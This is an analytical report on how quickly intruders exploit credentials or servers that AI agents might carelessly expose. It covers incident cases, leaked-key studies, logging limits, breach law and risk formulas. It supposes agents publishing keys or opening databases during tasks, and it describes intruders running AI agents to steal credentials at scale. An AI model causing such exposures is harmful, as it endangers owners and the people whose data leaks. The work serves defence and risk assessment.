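*An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in 27 cases measured by the security company Elastic, intruders used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after malware infected a victim's computer. The malware collects saved passwords and browser sessions. In 12 of the cases, a web page had persuaded the victim to run a malicious command. The average doesn't show how much the cases varied.

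SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes the campaign that Google reported, in which an intruder broke into one organisation's cloud and ran AI agents from there with written instructions. The agents stole thousands of credentials from other organisations in under six hours, fixing problems and changing internet addresses without human help.

*React2Keys*, a report by the security company CloudSEK, describes a larger campaign that stole more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims. *An AI-assisted hacking campaign stole over 50,000 logins from 19,000 servers* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that it lasted ten days, an average of one server every 45 seconds. The "victims" are servers, and CloudSEK links the campaign to only about 400 organisations by name or association. The "logins" include API keys and database passwords, and average fewer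 than three per server.

| Case | What the intruder did | Time | How it began |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS account, November 2025 | Went from stolen keys to full control | 8 minutes | Configuration mistake |
| Marimo server, May 2026 | Copied an internal database using an AI agent | Under 2 minutes for the copying | Software flaw |
| Marimo server, reported September 2026 | Reached a second system by hand-written program | 8 seconds, six hours into the session | Software flaw |
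| Elastic's 27 cases, reported November 2026 | Logged in with stolen credentials | 8 minutes on average | Malware |
| Google's case, reported September 2026 | Took thousands of credentials using AI agents | Under 6 hours | Break-in to an organisation's cloud |
| React2Keys, November 2026 | Took over 50,000 credentials | 10 days | Software flaw |

Only the first case clearly began with the kind of mistake a careless agent might make. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that the keys were test credentials left in a public bucket. The bucket held data for the company's own AI models, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*. Somebody may have thought the keys and the bucket were unimportant, but together they led to control of the whole account. Sysdig attributes part of the intrusion's speed to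 AI in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026).

The other cases still help show what could happen after an agent's mistake, but only if the mistake gives an intruder similar access. The Marimo flaw let an intruder run commands on a server that held cloud keys, whereas a publicly readable bucket of product pictures exposes only the pictures. The React2Keys total is even less useful for judging agents' mistakes, because it depends on how many servers had that flaw. ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026) notes that the flaw was a year old, so these owners had gone months without installing the fix.

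### More intruders are looking for credentials

Intruders who exploit software flaws increasingly use them to look for passwords and keys. *Credential harvesting goes from fringe activity to major exploitation trend* (Markovic, 2026) reports figures from VulnCheck, a company that records attacks on its decoy systems. About 1% of the attacks recorded in January 2026 tried to steal credentials. The share was 34.5% by September and 13% for the whole period from January to November.

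The September figure somewhat overstates the change, because attacks using React2Shell, the flaw behind React2Keys, fell that month, which reduced the total. But the number of attempts also grew, from about 17,000 in July to 99,000 in October. One flaw in the web software Next.js accounted for 68,000 of October's attempts, so part of the growth may come from a few busy programs that happened to target it.

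These figures count attempts against decoys, not successful thefts, and all of the attempts used software flaws, so they would not include a file that an agent made public. They do show that intruders' programs already look for files an agent could make public. Attempts to read .env files, where developers often keep a program's passwords and keys, came from 2,840 addresses.

VulnCheck first saw attempts to steal keys for AI services in May and had recorded 1,756 by November. These attempts came from 406 addresses, far fewer than the 1,687 from which it saw searches for AWS keys. Searches for the login files of coding agents such as Claude Code came from five addresses or fewer for each kind of file.

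### Three human mistakes

People made these mistakes long before agents could, and the outcomes of some older cases are well documented. In July 2020 AI researchers at Microsoft put a link on GitHub so that others could download their image-recognition models. The link opened the entire storage account instead of one folder, and it let anyone read, change or delete the files. The security company Wiz found 38 terabytes of data there, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

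Wiz told Microsoft about the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. The exposure had lasted almost three years. Microsoft said that the account contained no customer data and that the link had put no other internal services at risk. Neither company reported any abuse.

The amount of data exposed is a poor measure of the possible harm. Copying 38 terabytes over a gigabit connection would take about three and a half days, but a stranger who looked only for passwords could have found them in minutes. A stranger could also have altered the AI models that other people came to download, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

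At Uber, a much smaller mistake led to a confirmed theft. An engineer had published an AWS key on GitHub that gave full access to Uber's stored files. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, an intruder used the key on 12 May 2014 to open a file with the names and driving licence numbers of more than 100,000 people. A few hundred of the records also contained bank account or social security numbers. Uber did not discover the theft until September, about four months later. The exposure window lasted from the key's publication until at least the theft, and probably months longer.

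In 2016 intruders got into one of Uber's private GitHub repositories, found an AWS key and used it to take data on about 57 million riders and drivers. They demanded money, and Uber paid them $100,000. Uber later agreed to pay US states $148 million for concealing the breach. The case shows how much data a single key can expose and how the cost can grow when a company hides a breach. It doesn't show what happens when someone publishes a key, because this one was never public.

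The longest of these windows, at Toyota, lasted nearly five years. A contractor published source code for one of the carmaker's online services on GitHub in December 2017, including a key to a server with customer data, and Toyota discovered this in September 2022. The key could have exposed the email addresses of 296,019 customers. Toyota found no sign that anyone had taken them but could not rule it out.

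The confirmed consequences in these three cases range from no known harm after years of exposure to the theft of 100,000 people's details. The cases are famous, so they aren't a random sample. Companies rarely publicise small leaks that came to nothing, and thefts that nobody noticed don't get reported at all.

### Could a careless agent cause a catastrophe?

A catastrophe here means something far worse than a large data breach, such as a long failure of power or water supplies, many deaths, or the theft of an AI model that could help someone cause them. Suppose an agent at an electricity company publishes a key while fixing a program. The example is invented. For a catastrophe to follow, several more things would have to happen:

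1. The key gives access to a system that matters, or to another system that leads there.
2. Somebody finds the key before the company revokes it.
3. That person, or someone who buys the key, recognises what it opens.
4. They want to cause a disaster, or cause one by accident.
5. The company's other defences fail to stop them.

There is good evidence that the first three can happen, at least separately. Companies give agents broad access, and people have published very powerful keys, as the CISA contractor did. Intruders also sort what they find by value. The React2Keys intruder's software estimated the cash value of every secret and tested the most valuable ones first. The DFIR Report's *Bissa scanner exposed* (2026) describes another operation, in which an intruder used Claude Code and OpenClaw to help pick out the most valuable victims.

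A company with an important system can't rely on going unnoticed among thousands of low-value targets if a program ranks them all within minutes. This holds even though few exposed systems could contribute to a disaster and an intruder looking for money may ignore the rest.

There is much less evidence for the fourth step. The intruders in these cases mostly wanted computing power, credentials or ransom money, and causing a blackout would earn them little. Governments and their hackers may have other aims. Google suspects that a group linked to China broke into cloud systems to run its own AI model there, away from the monitoring that AI companies do. That would be a state-linked intrusion for a purpose other than money, but running a model is very different from sabotage.

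The disagreement is probably mainly about the fifth step. Companies usually have several layers of defence, so that if one fails, another can still stop an intruder. In Unit 42's experiment, AWS quarantined the leaked key within two minutes, which would have prevented the mining if the researchers had left the quarantine in place. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) finds that AI-run attack tools use the same techniques and exploit the same weaknesses as earlier attacks, but faster and against more organisations. Limited permissions and separated networks should therefore still help.

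The layers give their full combined protection only if they fail independently. Three such layers that each stopped 90% of intruders would let only one in a thousand past all of them. But a key with administrative control may get an intruder past all three at once. In the AWS case of November 2025, an intruder went from test credentials to control of the account in eight minutes, which left people little time to respond. An agent with wide access makes such a joint failure more likely, since any credentials it leaks may carry the same access.

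Intruders have already attacked organisations where a failure could be serious. CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI-run tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The alert does not link any of these incidents to an agent's careless change or report that any of them caused a disaster.

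AI laboratories are a particular concern because a stolen model could itself be dangerous. PixelLeak affected a leading laboratory, but it exposed screenshots rather than models. The extortionists Google described did steal AI models, though the reports don't say that any of them were among the most capable. A very large model may also take longer to copy than the window lasts. A terabyte takes over two hours on a gigabit connection, so a 30-minute window might be too short unless the intruder had a faster connection or used the window to set up another way in.

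Many exposures, including the Microsoft, Toyota and CISA cases and, so far, PixelLeak, have led to no known abuse. If strangers routinely turned exposures into disasters, some of these would probably have ended much worse. But these cases are weak evidence about very rare events. Even if 1,000 similar exposures had all passed without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 330, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. With hundreds of thousands of exposures, even a far lower rate would matter.

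The evidence suggests that some careless agents will cause expensive breaches, perhaps on the scale of Uber's, because an intruder can use a leaked key in the same way whether a person or an agent published it. The possibility of a catastrophe is an extrapolation, because nobody has documented the full chain of events it would require. Most of those events have happened in separate cases, but there is too little data to say how likely the whole chain is.

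## What can be repaired or established after the setting is restored?

After closing an exposure, the owner still has to decide what else to repair, often without knowing whether anyone got in. The options depend on what outsiders could reach.

| What outsiders could reach | What the owner can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A secret nobody has used | Revoke it | Nothing, once it stops working |
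| A secret somebody has used | Revoke it and check every system it opened | Copied data and planted access |
| A server | Rebuild it from a clean copy | Data copied before the rebuild |
| Paid computing time | Switch off the machines and ask for a refund | The bill, if the provider refuses |
| Personal records | Warn the people concerned | Every copy |
| Source code | Replace any secrets in it | Every copy |
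| Unreleased plans | Change the plans or announce them early | Every copy |

Rebuilding a server means replacing everything on it with software and data the owner trusts, which is safer than looking for whatever an intruder changed. *Guidelines 01/2021 on Examples regarding Data Breach Notification* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which guides the enforcement of EU data protection law, describes the steps. The owner returns the affected systems to a known clean state, fixes the weakness and, if possible, compares the database with a secure backup. In the invented shop, this comparison could reveal the account that the stranger created at 14:24, as long as the backup was made before then and included the list of accounts.

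Checking everything a leaked secret gave access to can take far longer than revoking the secret. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for keys to 14 online services and found 1,748 that worked. These included 119 GitHub tokens, which gave access to 9,720 repositories, 4,270 of them private. Anyone holding the tokens could have changed the code in all of them. One token gave access to 3,496 repositories, and its owner would have to check each one to be sure nobody had altered it.

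Owners can also be wrong about what a key gives access to. One of the GitHub tokens belonged to a developer of software for radio transmitters, which manufacturers around the world use in drones and toys. When the researchers got in touch, the developer replied that the token could only read public repositories, but then checked and found that it gave full access. The developer revoked the token and found no sign of tampering in the history of changes.

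Nobody can make exposed personal records secret again, but warning the people affected can prevent some of the harm. A customer who learns that a stranger has their card number can block the card, although they can't change their date of birth. Unreleased plans become less sensitive with time. The software vendor in PixelLeak exposed features weeks or months before release, and the screenshots will matter much less once those features are out. Encryption can protect copied data if the intruder doesn't have the key, though the EDPB notes that advances in code-breaking could make such copies readable later.

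### Why deleting the original leaves copies

An owner can delete a file and even rewrite the repository's history, but those changes don't automatically carry over to forks in other people's accounts, which the owner doesn't control. Chen and colleagues saw this happen after they reported agent skills that had secrets in their published files. Developers removed the secrets from 107 repositories, but the same secrets stayed in more than 50 independent forks. The paper's abstract says developers fixed 91.6% of such cases, which would be about 98 of the 107 affected skills.

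A secret in a fork is dangerous only if it still works, and the number of forks doesn't show how many developers had revoked their secrets. Finding every copy is also difficult because people rename them. One malicious program in the study had spread to 330 files in 70 repositories under 15 skill names.

Search engines, web archives and services that check links for malicious software also save copies of pages automatically. A company's own email security software may make a private link public by forwarding it as suspicious to one of these link-checking services, which then lists it in a public report.

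For *The Silent Spill* (2026), Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues collected about 6.1 million links from five public sources and found 12,331 that seemed to expose something sensitive. The link-checking service URLScan.io supplied 7,826 of these, and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, supplied 1,806. The 12,331 links included 26 for resetting a password. The researchers checked 232 of the results by hand and rejected 28, so roughly one in eight of the total may be a false alarm.

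Secrets also end up in the data that developers use to train AI models. Truffle Security's *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) reports leaked AWS keys in 3,394 public datasets on Hugging Face. Most of these datasets are snapshots of public code, so a key published once on GitHub may now be on the computer of everyone who downloaded a dataset containing it. Of the 64,024 leaked keys the company found, 43% were in more than one place.

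Published software packages spread in a similar way. Many companies and universities run mirrors, servers that keep their own copies of packages so people can install them faster. If a developer withdraws a package because it contains a password, a mirror may keep offering it.

Once the owner has revoked a secret, these copies of it no longer matter. For personal records or source code, the owner can only ask each site to take its copy down. That is still worth doing because fewer people will find the material, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already saved.

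### How often owners skip the repair

Revoking an exposed secret is the only repair that reliably works, but many owners never do it. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% still worked a year later.

The keys that Demir and colleagues found on websites in their main sample, taken in September 2025, had been public for 12 months on average. The shortest exposure lasted one month and the longest 60, which was as far back as the researchers looked. A typical leaked key may well disappear sooner than the average suggests, because a sample taken at one time misses most short exposures, as the surveys of open databases do. But these keys were still public when the researchers found them, so each exposure lasted longer than the study could measure.

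Demir and colleagues then tested whether a warning would help. They sent 9,746 emails, of which 58% bounced, and reached the owners of about 1,700 websites. Each message named the exposed key and suggested removing and revoking it. The researchers checked the websites and keys daily for two weeks and again after about six months.

| Time after the first email | Keys still on a website | Keys still working |
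|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,405 | 1,175 |
| 14 days | 706 | 865 |
| 172 days | 1,019 | 660 |

(The starting totals differ, probably because three services blocked the researchers' tests of whether keys still worked.)

Within two weeks of the warning emails, owners had taken down half of the keys but revoked only 26%. The emails probably helped, since only about 10% of keys disappeared in the first month without a warning, but the study had no matching group of owners who weren't emailed. After six months, 56% of the keys still worked.

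More keys were on the websites after six months than after two weeks, which Demir and colleagues attribute to owners accidentally exposing them again. This could easily happen on sites that a program builds from source files. If somebody deletes the key from the finished page but leaves it in the source, the next update puts it back. A revoked key could reappear the same way without doing any harm.

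Some owners probably think that removing a key is enough. Others may leave it active because they know it is for an old account, or because revoking it would stop several of their programs from working. Even a very large organisation may stop at removal. The researchers found AWS keys belonging to a bank that regulators consider critical to the world's financial system. The keys gave full control of several services, including the one that stored other secrets. The paper reports that the bank promptly removed the keys from the exposed files but does not mention revocation.

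Whether owners revoke a key also seems to depend on which service issued it. After two weeks, owners had revoked 55% of the AWS keys but only one key each for the messaging service Telegram and the link-shortening service Bitly.

### Old keys with full control

Truffle Security rechecked leaked AWS keys in August 2026 and found that owners had left 88% of them working. The company could see when 2,903 of the working keys were created, and half of those were more than five years old. The keys may have leaked long after they were created, so their age doesn't show how long they have been exposed.

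In 86% of those 2,903 cases, the user had no newer key, and Truffle Security concludes that the owners had never rotated the leaked keys. The figure doesn't show how often owners rotate leaked keys in general, because the group includes only keys that still worked, which excludes any that an owner had properly replaced and revoked. In the other 14%, the user had a newer key but the leaked one still worked. Those owners may have started a rotation without finishing it.

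Truffle Security linked 817 of the working keys to businesses, and 768 of them (94%) gave full control of the business's AWS account. The share is probably lower among all leaked business keys. The company identified businesses partly by reading the account's contact details, which limited keys often don't allow, so businesses with limited keys were harder to recognise. This doesn't inflate the count of 768, which is large enough to be worrying by itself. The company published the study when it launched a product that shows what a leaked key can reach.

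Some owners had ignored a direct warning. AWS had quarantined 929 of the users whose keys still worked, and at least 112 of them had been in quarantine for about three years.

Many of these accounts are probably abandoned experiments. Among those whose spending Truffle Security could see, the median bill for July 2026 was three cents, so most owners had no reason to think about the account. But 50 accounts had bills of more than $1,000 that month, nine of them more than $10,000, and presumably somebody was still using those.

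### What access logs record

To find out whether anyone got in, an owner looks at logs, which are automatic records of what happened on a system and when. But a system may log changes to settings in detail without logging who read the files.

AWS's main log, CloudTrail, records by default when somebody creates, modifies or deletes a resource such as a bucket. AWS's security advice page *WKLD.07* warns that these entries leave out the reading and writing of individual files. The owner has to turn on a separate record of file activity, which costs extra, as AWS's *Logging data events* explains.

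Suppose an agent makes a bucket of invoices public at 10:00 and private again at 10:30. The example is invented. The owner would be able to find out the following:

| Question | Default log | With file-access logging already on |
|---|---|---|
| When was the bucket public? | Yes | Yes |
| Which account changed the setting? | Yes | Yes |
| Did anyone download an invoice? | No | Yes |
| Which invoices? | No | Yes |
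| Who were the visitors? | No | Usually only their internet addresses |

Turning on file-access logging at 10:31 would not help, because it records only what happens from then on. The last row is a problem even with full logging, since people can download from a public bucket without logging in.

If an intruder had a key to the account and the owner had only the default log, the owner can see what the intruder changed but not which files they read. According to *Aren't AWS Cloud Investigations the same as On-Prem?* (2025), an investigator's blog post, the owner then has to tell its lawyers to assume that the intruder took every file in every bucket whose contents the intruder had permission to list.

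On some other services, the owner can't buy a better record. Wiz's 2026 comparison, *S3 Clones in the Neoclouds*, examined six smaller providers whose storage works with the same tools as Amazon's.

| Provider | Can a bucket be public? | Are there logs of file access? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Yes | Yes, but off by default |
| Nebius | Yes | Yes |
| DigitalOcean | Yes | Yes |
| Vultr | Yes | No |
| Cloudflare | Yes | No |
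| Crusoe | No | No |
| Lambda Labs | No | No |

If an agent made a bucket public on Vultr or Cloudflare, the owner would have no file-access log to show whether anyone had downloaded from it. Crusoe and Lambda Labs don't allow public buckets, but somebody with a leaked key could still read the files. Lambda Labs also keeps no log of storage changes, so its customers might not be able to confirm when a bucket was created or deleted.

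Access logs can also lack the detail an owner needs. Amazon S3 Vectors is a storage service that helps AI models look up relevant documents. Security researchers found that even with full logging on, its logs show that someone accessed a collection but not which items, according to the tl;dr sec newsletter *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin', Agentic Incident Response Notebooks*. The owner then has to search the whole collection by hand for anything an intruder added.

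The owner's logs don't cover copies stored elsewhere. If a stranger reads a password in a fork or a web archive, any record of the visit belongs to whoever runs that site. The owner finds out only if the stranger then uses the password.

### When there is no record of a theft

A missing log entry is good evidence that an event didn't happen only if the log would have recorded the event and nobody could have altered the log. In one of the fictional cases in the EDPB's guidelines, a manufacturer's logs meet both conditions. An intruder has locked the company's files, but the company logs all data leaving its network. The logs show no outgoing data at the time of the attack, and after an expert investigation the company concludes with certainty that the intruder took nothing.

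The guidelines contrast this with an employment agency where somebody hid a malicious program on the website for a month. The agency can establish that 213 job applications may have been affected. But the program could erase the traces of its own thefts, so the agency can't use clean logs to rule out that the intruder copied the applications.

According to the EDPB's consultation draft of January 2021, an owner can't treat a missing log entry as proof that nobody took the data unless it also sends its logs to a separate central server. When the details of the access are uncertain, the owner should assess the risk as if the worse possibility were true.

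How far logs can be trusted after an agent's mistake depends on what the agent opened. Someone who only downloads from a public bucket can't edit the owner's logs, so a complete file-access log would be trustworthy. But someone who enters a database with full control may be able to change the database's own access records. The invented shop turned off the login check, so it would need a record from outside the database, such as its cloud provider's log of network connections.

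An owner with no log of file access may still have a record of how much data left the system. If a bucket holds a terabyte and only a few megabytes went out while it was public, nobody copied most of it. The total is much less useful for ruling out a small theft, because a password file may be smaller than a photograph and its download would not stand out from ordinary traffic.

### What the law requires when nobody knows

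In the EU, an owner may have only a few days to act on incomplete evidence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to" it. The definition includes accidents, so an agent's careless change can cause a breach even if no criminal is involved.

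The owner must notify the national data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, if feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. An owner who notifies the authority later must explain the delay. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, the owner must also tell them. The owner must record every breach, including those that require no notice.

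The 72 hours start when the owner becomes aware of the breach, rather than when the exposure occurs. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), an owner is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. The owner may investigate briefly before that point, but the investigation must begin promptly.

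Suppose the invented shop is subject to this law. At 17:00 its email provider complains about bulk messages. The shop kept its email key in its database, so it checks the database and discovers that the port was open that afternoon. It now has good reason to think that a stranger read the customer table, so the 72 hours would probably start that evening. If the stranger had copied the table without using the key, the shop might never have found out.

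It is less clear what an owner must do when it knows about an exposure but can't tell whether anyone viewed the data. The closest example in the guidelines is a lost USB stick with unencrypted personal data. Its owner must report the loss even though it may never learn whether anyone read the files. But the EDPB's reason is that the owner has lost access to the data, which is itself a kind of breach. An owner whose bucket was public for half an hour still has all its files, so that reason doesn't apply.

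An owner that doesn't report because it has no logs is still taking a risk. The GDPR requires measures that can establish immediately whether a breach has occurred, and the EDPB regards the ability to detect a breach as an essential part of security. An authority can therefore penalise the owner for inadequate security as well as for failing to report. The fine for failing to report can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

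US law is stricter about this kind of doubt when the data is health information. Under the breach notification rule of HIPAA, the country's health privacy law, an improper disclosure of patient records counts as a breach unless the organisation can show a low probability that anyone compromised the records. A hospital could make a strong case with complete logs that show no downloads. If it had never turned on file-access logging, it would have much less evidence, even if no stranger had ever opened a file.

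In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the EU's breach-reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for breaches likely to create a high risk, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). As of summer 2026, a European Parliament committee had not yet decided on the proposal. If it becomes law, an owner that exposes a list of email addresses for half an hour may be able to judge that the risk is not high and tell nobody outside the company.

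## How does the risk grow with the length and number of windows?

A simple formula gives a rough estimate of the chance that somebody abused a database that an agent left open for five minutes. It also shows which facts the estimate depends on.

### The constant-rate formula

Suppose that abuse arrives at a constant average rate $r$ and that each arrival is independent of the others. Divide a window of length $t$ into $n$ short slices. The chance of abuse in one slice is about $rt/n$, so the chance of getting through all of them safely is $(1 - rt/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-rt}$ as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one abuse is therefore

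$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-rt}.$$

Suppose half of all exposures of a given kind are first abused within 30 minutes. Then $r = \ln 2 / 30$, or about 0.023 per minute, and the chance of abuse is 11% after 5 minutes, 75% after an hour and almost 100% after a day. Cutting a ten-minute window to five nearly halves the risk, from 21% to 11%, but cutting a one-day window to half a day barely changes it.

### A delay before anyone notices

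The formula gives some risk from the first second, but in the experiment by Codatus, nobody outside used a key before the sixth minute. If outsiders can't notice an exposure for an initial delay $d$, the chance of abuse is zero during that delay and $1 - e^{-r(t-d)}$ afterwards. An owner who closes the window before $d$ avoids the harm.

The delay $d$ depends on where the exposure happens. On GitHub, scanners probably have to wait for the delayed activity feed, which peternovakdev also thinks they were watching. GitHub's own secret scanning doesn't depend on that feed, and it reported even the keys from the 60-second repositories to AWS. On npm, where ThreatDown lists a first use in under a minute, $d$ may be close to zero. Scanners don't need a feed to find an open port, and one that tries every address may reach it in the first second.

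### Exposures that nobody abuses

A constant rate also implies that every exposure eventually leads to abuse. But at least 18 of the 60 keys that Codatus exposed for longer than a minute went unused, and the working keys that Demir and colleagues found on websites had been public for a year on average. If the median time to abuse were 30 minutes, the chance of a key going unused for even one day would be about one in 280 trillion. Some of the website keys may have been abused without anyone noticing, but it is more likely that many exposed keys are never abused.

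If $c$ is the share of exposures that somebody would eventually abuse, the formula becomes

$$P(t) = c\left(1 - e^{-r(t-d)}\right) \quad \text{for } t > d.$$

The table uses a six-minute delay and sets $c$ at 70%, the highest share that fits Codatus's longer groups.

| Length of window | Constant rate only | With the delay | With the delay and 30% never abused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 11% | 0% | 0% |
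| 30 minutes | 50% | 43% | 30% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 71% | 50% |
| 1 day | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 70% |

Even 70% is a high estimate, because it includes every check of whether a key worked. Someone looked around the account behind the key in only 2 of the 60 cases.

### The rate depends on what counts as abuse

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys of the AI server software Ollama for 84 days, two in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. Their counts of visiting addresses give very different rates for different kinds of visit.

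| What the visitor did | New addresses per decoy | Chance in a 30-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| Anything at all | 13 a day | 24% |
| Asked a model to generate text | 4 a day | 9% |
| Tried to make the server download a model | 1 every 4 days | 0.5% |

The percentages come from putting these rates into the constant-rate formula. They are probably too low, because the rates count each address only once per decoy and about two thirds of visitors came back. Asking for text is abuse because it uses the owner's computer without permission, but most of the requests were trivial tests such as multiplying seven by eight.

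A decoy at the University of Dhaka shows a wider gap. *What we learned from 63,000 attacks in 12 days* (2026), published by APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, reports 63,247 hits, or one every 16 seconds. Only 14 led to an attempt to download malware, or one every 21 hours. A 30-minute window is almost certain to receive a hit but has only about a 2% chance of a malware download attempt.

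The security company OffSeq separated real attacks on its five decoys from login attempts and scans. Its *A connection is not an exploit* (2026) reports that 3,572 of 5.4 million events labelled with a known software flaw carried a working exploit. The five decoys together received one about every 11 minutes, or roughly one every 54 minutes each. Most of these exploits targeted flaws in particular web software and would have failed against a server that didn't run it.

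### Why many scanners shorten the wait

Suppose that each of $k$ scanners passes once a day at a random time, independently of the others. The chance that none has passed after a fraction $x$ of the day is $(1-x)^k$. Adding up that chance over the whole day gives the average wait for the first one:

$$\int_0^1 (1-x)^k\,dx = \frac{1}{k+1}\ \text{of a day}.$$

The average wait is 12 hours with one scanner, one hour with 23, and half an hour with 47, even though no single scanner is any faster. When $k$ is large, $(1-x)^k$ is close to $e^{-kx}$, so the constant-rate formula works fairly well even if every scanner runs on a strict daily schedule. The assumed median of 30 minutes corresponds to about 33 scanners that all abuse what they find.

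*Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) gives a real value of $k$ for one service. Its researchers ran a decoy server for medical images such as X-rays for nine months and concluded that such a server, if public, can expect 4 to 22 scans a day. At that rate, the average wait for the first scan would be about one to five hours. Most requests only checked that the server was answering, but about 12% searched for records, or one search every 15 or 16 hours.

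Counts of all incoming traffic are much higher. *A Multi-Cloud View of Internet Background Radiation* (Kempen, Mok and colleagues, 2026) recorded traffic to 336 silent cloud addresses in April 2025. The team divided the number of different senders in an hour by the number of addresses, which gave 77 for Google's cloud and 213 for DigitalOcean. A sender that contacted ten addresses counts only once, so a typical address received traffic from more senders than these figures suggest. The team also had far fewer addresses on DigitalOcean, which probably explains part of the gap between the providers. The senders were trying every kind of port, so far fewer would be looking for a particular database.

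More scanners shorten the wait only if they arrive independently. Ten scanners that use the same delayed feed will arrive at about the same time. Counting addresses can also overstate $k$, because one operation may use many of them. About 65% of the addresses that visited the four Ollama decoys contacted only one of them, and Elzer and colleagues suggest that some operations spread their scanning over separate pools of addresses.

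### When the rate is not constant

Real attacks come in bursts. Zhan, Xu and Xu (2016), in *Characterizing Honeypot-Captured Cyber Attacks*, analysed 220 days of attacks on 166 decoy addresses and found that the arrivals did not fit a constant-rate process. Busy periods tended to follow busy periods, and this pattern persisted over long stretches.

This matters when someone estimates $r$ by dividing a total by the number of days. Suppose a server receives 33 attacks a day. If they arrive independently, the chance of at least one in a 30-minute window is 50%. If the same 33 attacks arrive in bursts of ten, there are only 3.3 bursts a day, and the chance falls to about 7%, but a window that does coincide with a burst will contain many attacks.

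The rate can also change as an exposure ages. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (Shaffer and Voicu, 2026) allows for this in a model of attacks on software flaws by replacing $rt$ with $(t/\lambda)^k$, where $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$, now a shape parameter, determines whether the rate rises or falls. The rate falls when $k$ is below 1. Shaffer and Voicu estimated $k$ to be 0.605 from the times at which 1,362 flaws entered CISA's list of flaws known to have been exploited.

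A leaked key may follow a similar pattern, since many scanners look only at new material. If the median is still 30 minutes but $k$ is 0.6, the chance of abuse is 21% after 5 minutes instead of 11%, and 65% after an hour instead of 75%. Nobody has estimated $k$ for leaked keys, so these figures only illustrate how much the chance of abuse in a short window depends on $k$.

For an open server, the rate may rise instead, because a longer window gives search engines more time to list the server. Izhikevich and colleagues found that services listed on the search engines Censys and Shodan received more short spikes of traffic, probably from attackers who had just found them there.

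### A thousand openings

Even when each window is unlikely to be abused, abuse of at least one becomes nearly certain as the number of windows grows. If each of a thousand windows has an independent 1% chance of abuse, the chance that none is abused is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%. The chance of at least one abuse is more than 99.9%, and the expected number is ten. With only 69 windows, the chance of at least one abuse is already about 50%.

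At the assumed rate, a 26-second window carries a 1% risk. A thousand such windows add up to about seven hours, and under the constant-rate formula they get as many arrivals on average as a single seven-hour window. But if nobody can notice an exposure during its first six minutes, the thousand short windows are harmless, while the seven-hour one is still dangerous.

The number of openings grows with the number of agents. If a company runs a thousand agents that each do 50 tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 creates an opening, it will average five openings a day. If each opening has a 1% chance of being abused, there will be one abuse every 20 days on average. An engineer reviewing one agent's work might never see an opening.

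Shaffer and Voicu make the same point about computers with software flaws. They add up the hazard (the expected number of attacks per day) across a company's machines, and note that a large group of fairly safe machines can contribute more to the total than a small group of dangerous ones. A company that fixes only its riskiest machines may leave most of the total hazard in place.

### When agents share a habit

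The thousand openings are not independent if the agents work from the same instructions, like the dozen or more agents in PixelLeak that shared a skill for publishing screenshots. Anyone who works out where one agent puts its files can then look for the other agents' files.

The table compares three invented cases, each with an average 1% chance of abuse per opening. In the middle column, attackers have a 10% chance of learning the shared habit. The chance of abuse per opening is 9.1% if they learn it and 0.1% if they don't. In the last column, attackers have a 1% chance of learning the habit and abusing every opening.

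| | Independent openings | Partly shared fate | Fully shared fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of abuses | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one | Over 99.9% | 67% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 50 | Practically zero | 10% | 1% |
| Largest plausible number | About 20 | About 120 | 1,000 |

When agents share a habit, a year without abuse becomes more likely, but a disastrous year becomes worse. A company with no abuse so far therefore learns less from its record than it would if its agents made unrelated mistakes. In the last column, 99 out of 100 companies would see no abuse and might conclude that the habit was safe.

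Assuming independence can also exaggerate the risk. Shaffer and Voicu give the example of 15 flaws in one web framework, each with a 2% chance of exploitation. Treating them as independent gives a 26% chance that attackers exploit at least one. If in practice attackers exploit either all of the flaws or none, the chance is still about 2%, so the 26% figure is 13 times too high. They also describe hundreds of machines behind one vulnerable gateway, where the expected number of attacks stays the same but they come in clusters.

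### How much is at stake

The expected loss from a window is the chance of abuse multiplied by the harm it would cause. Suppose a customer database is open for five minutes and a theft would cost €1 million. At the assumed rate, the expected loss is about €110,000. Someone will almost certainly abuse a test server that is open all day, but if the cleanup costs €2,000, the expected loss from the database's five-minute window is about 55 times as large.

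With a six-minute delay, however, the expected loss from the database falls to zero, and the test server becomes the bigger risk. Anyone who dismisses short windows because of a delay therefore needs good evidence that the delay applies to the system in question.

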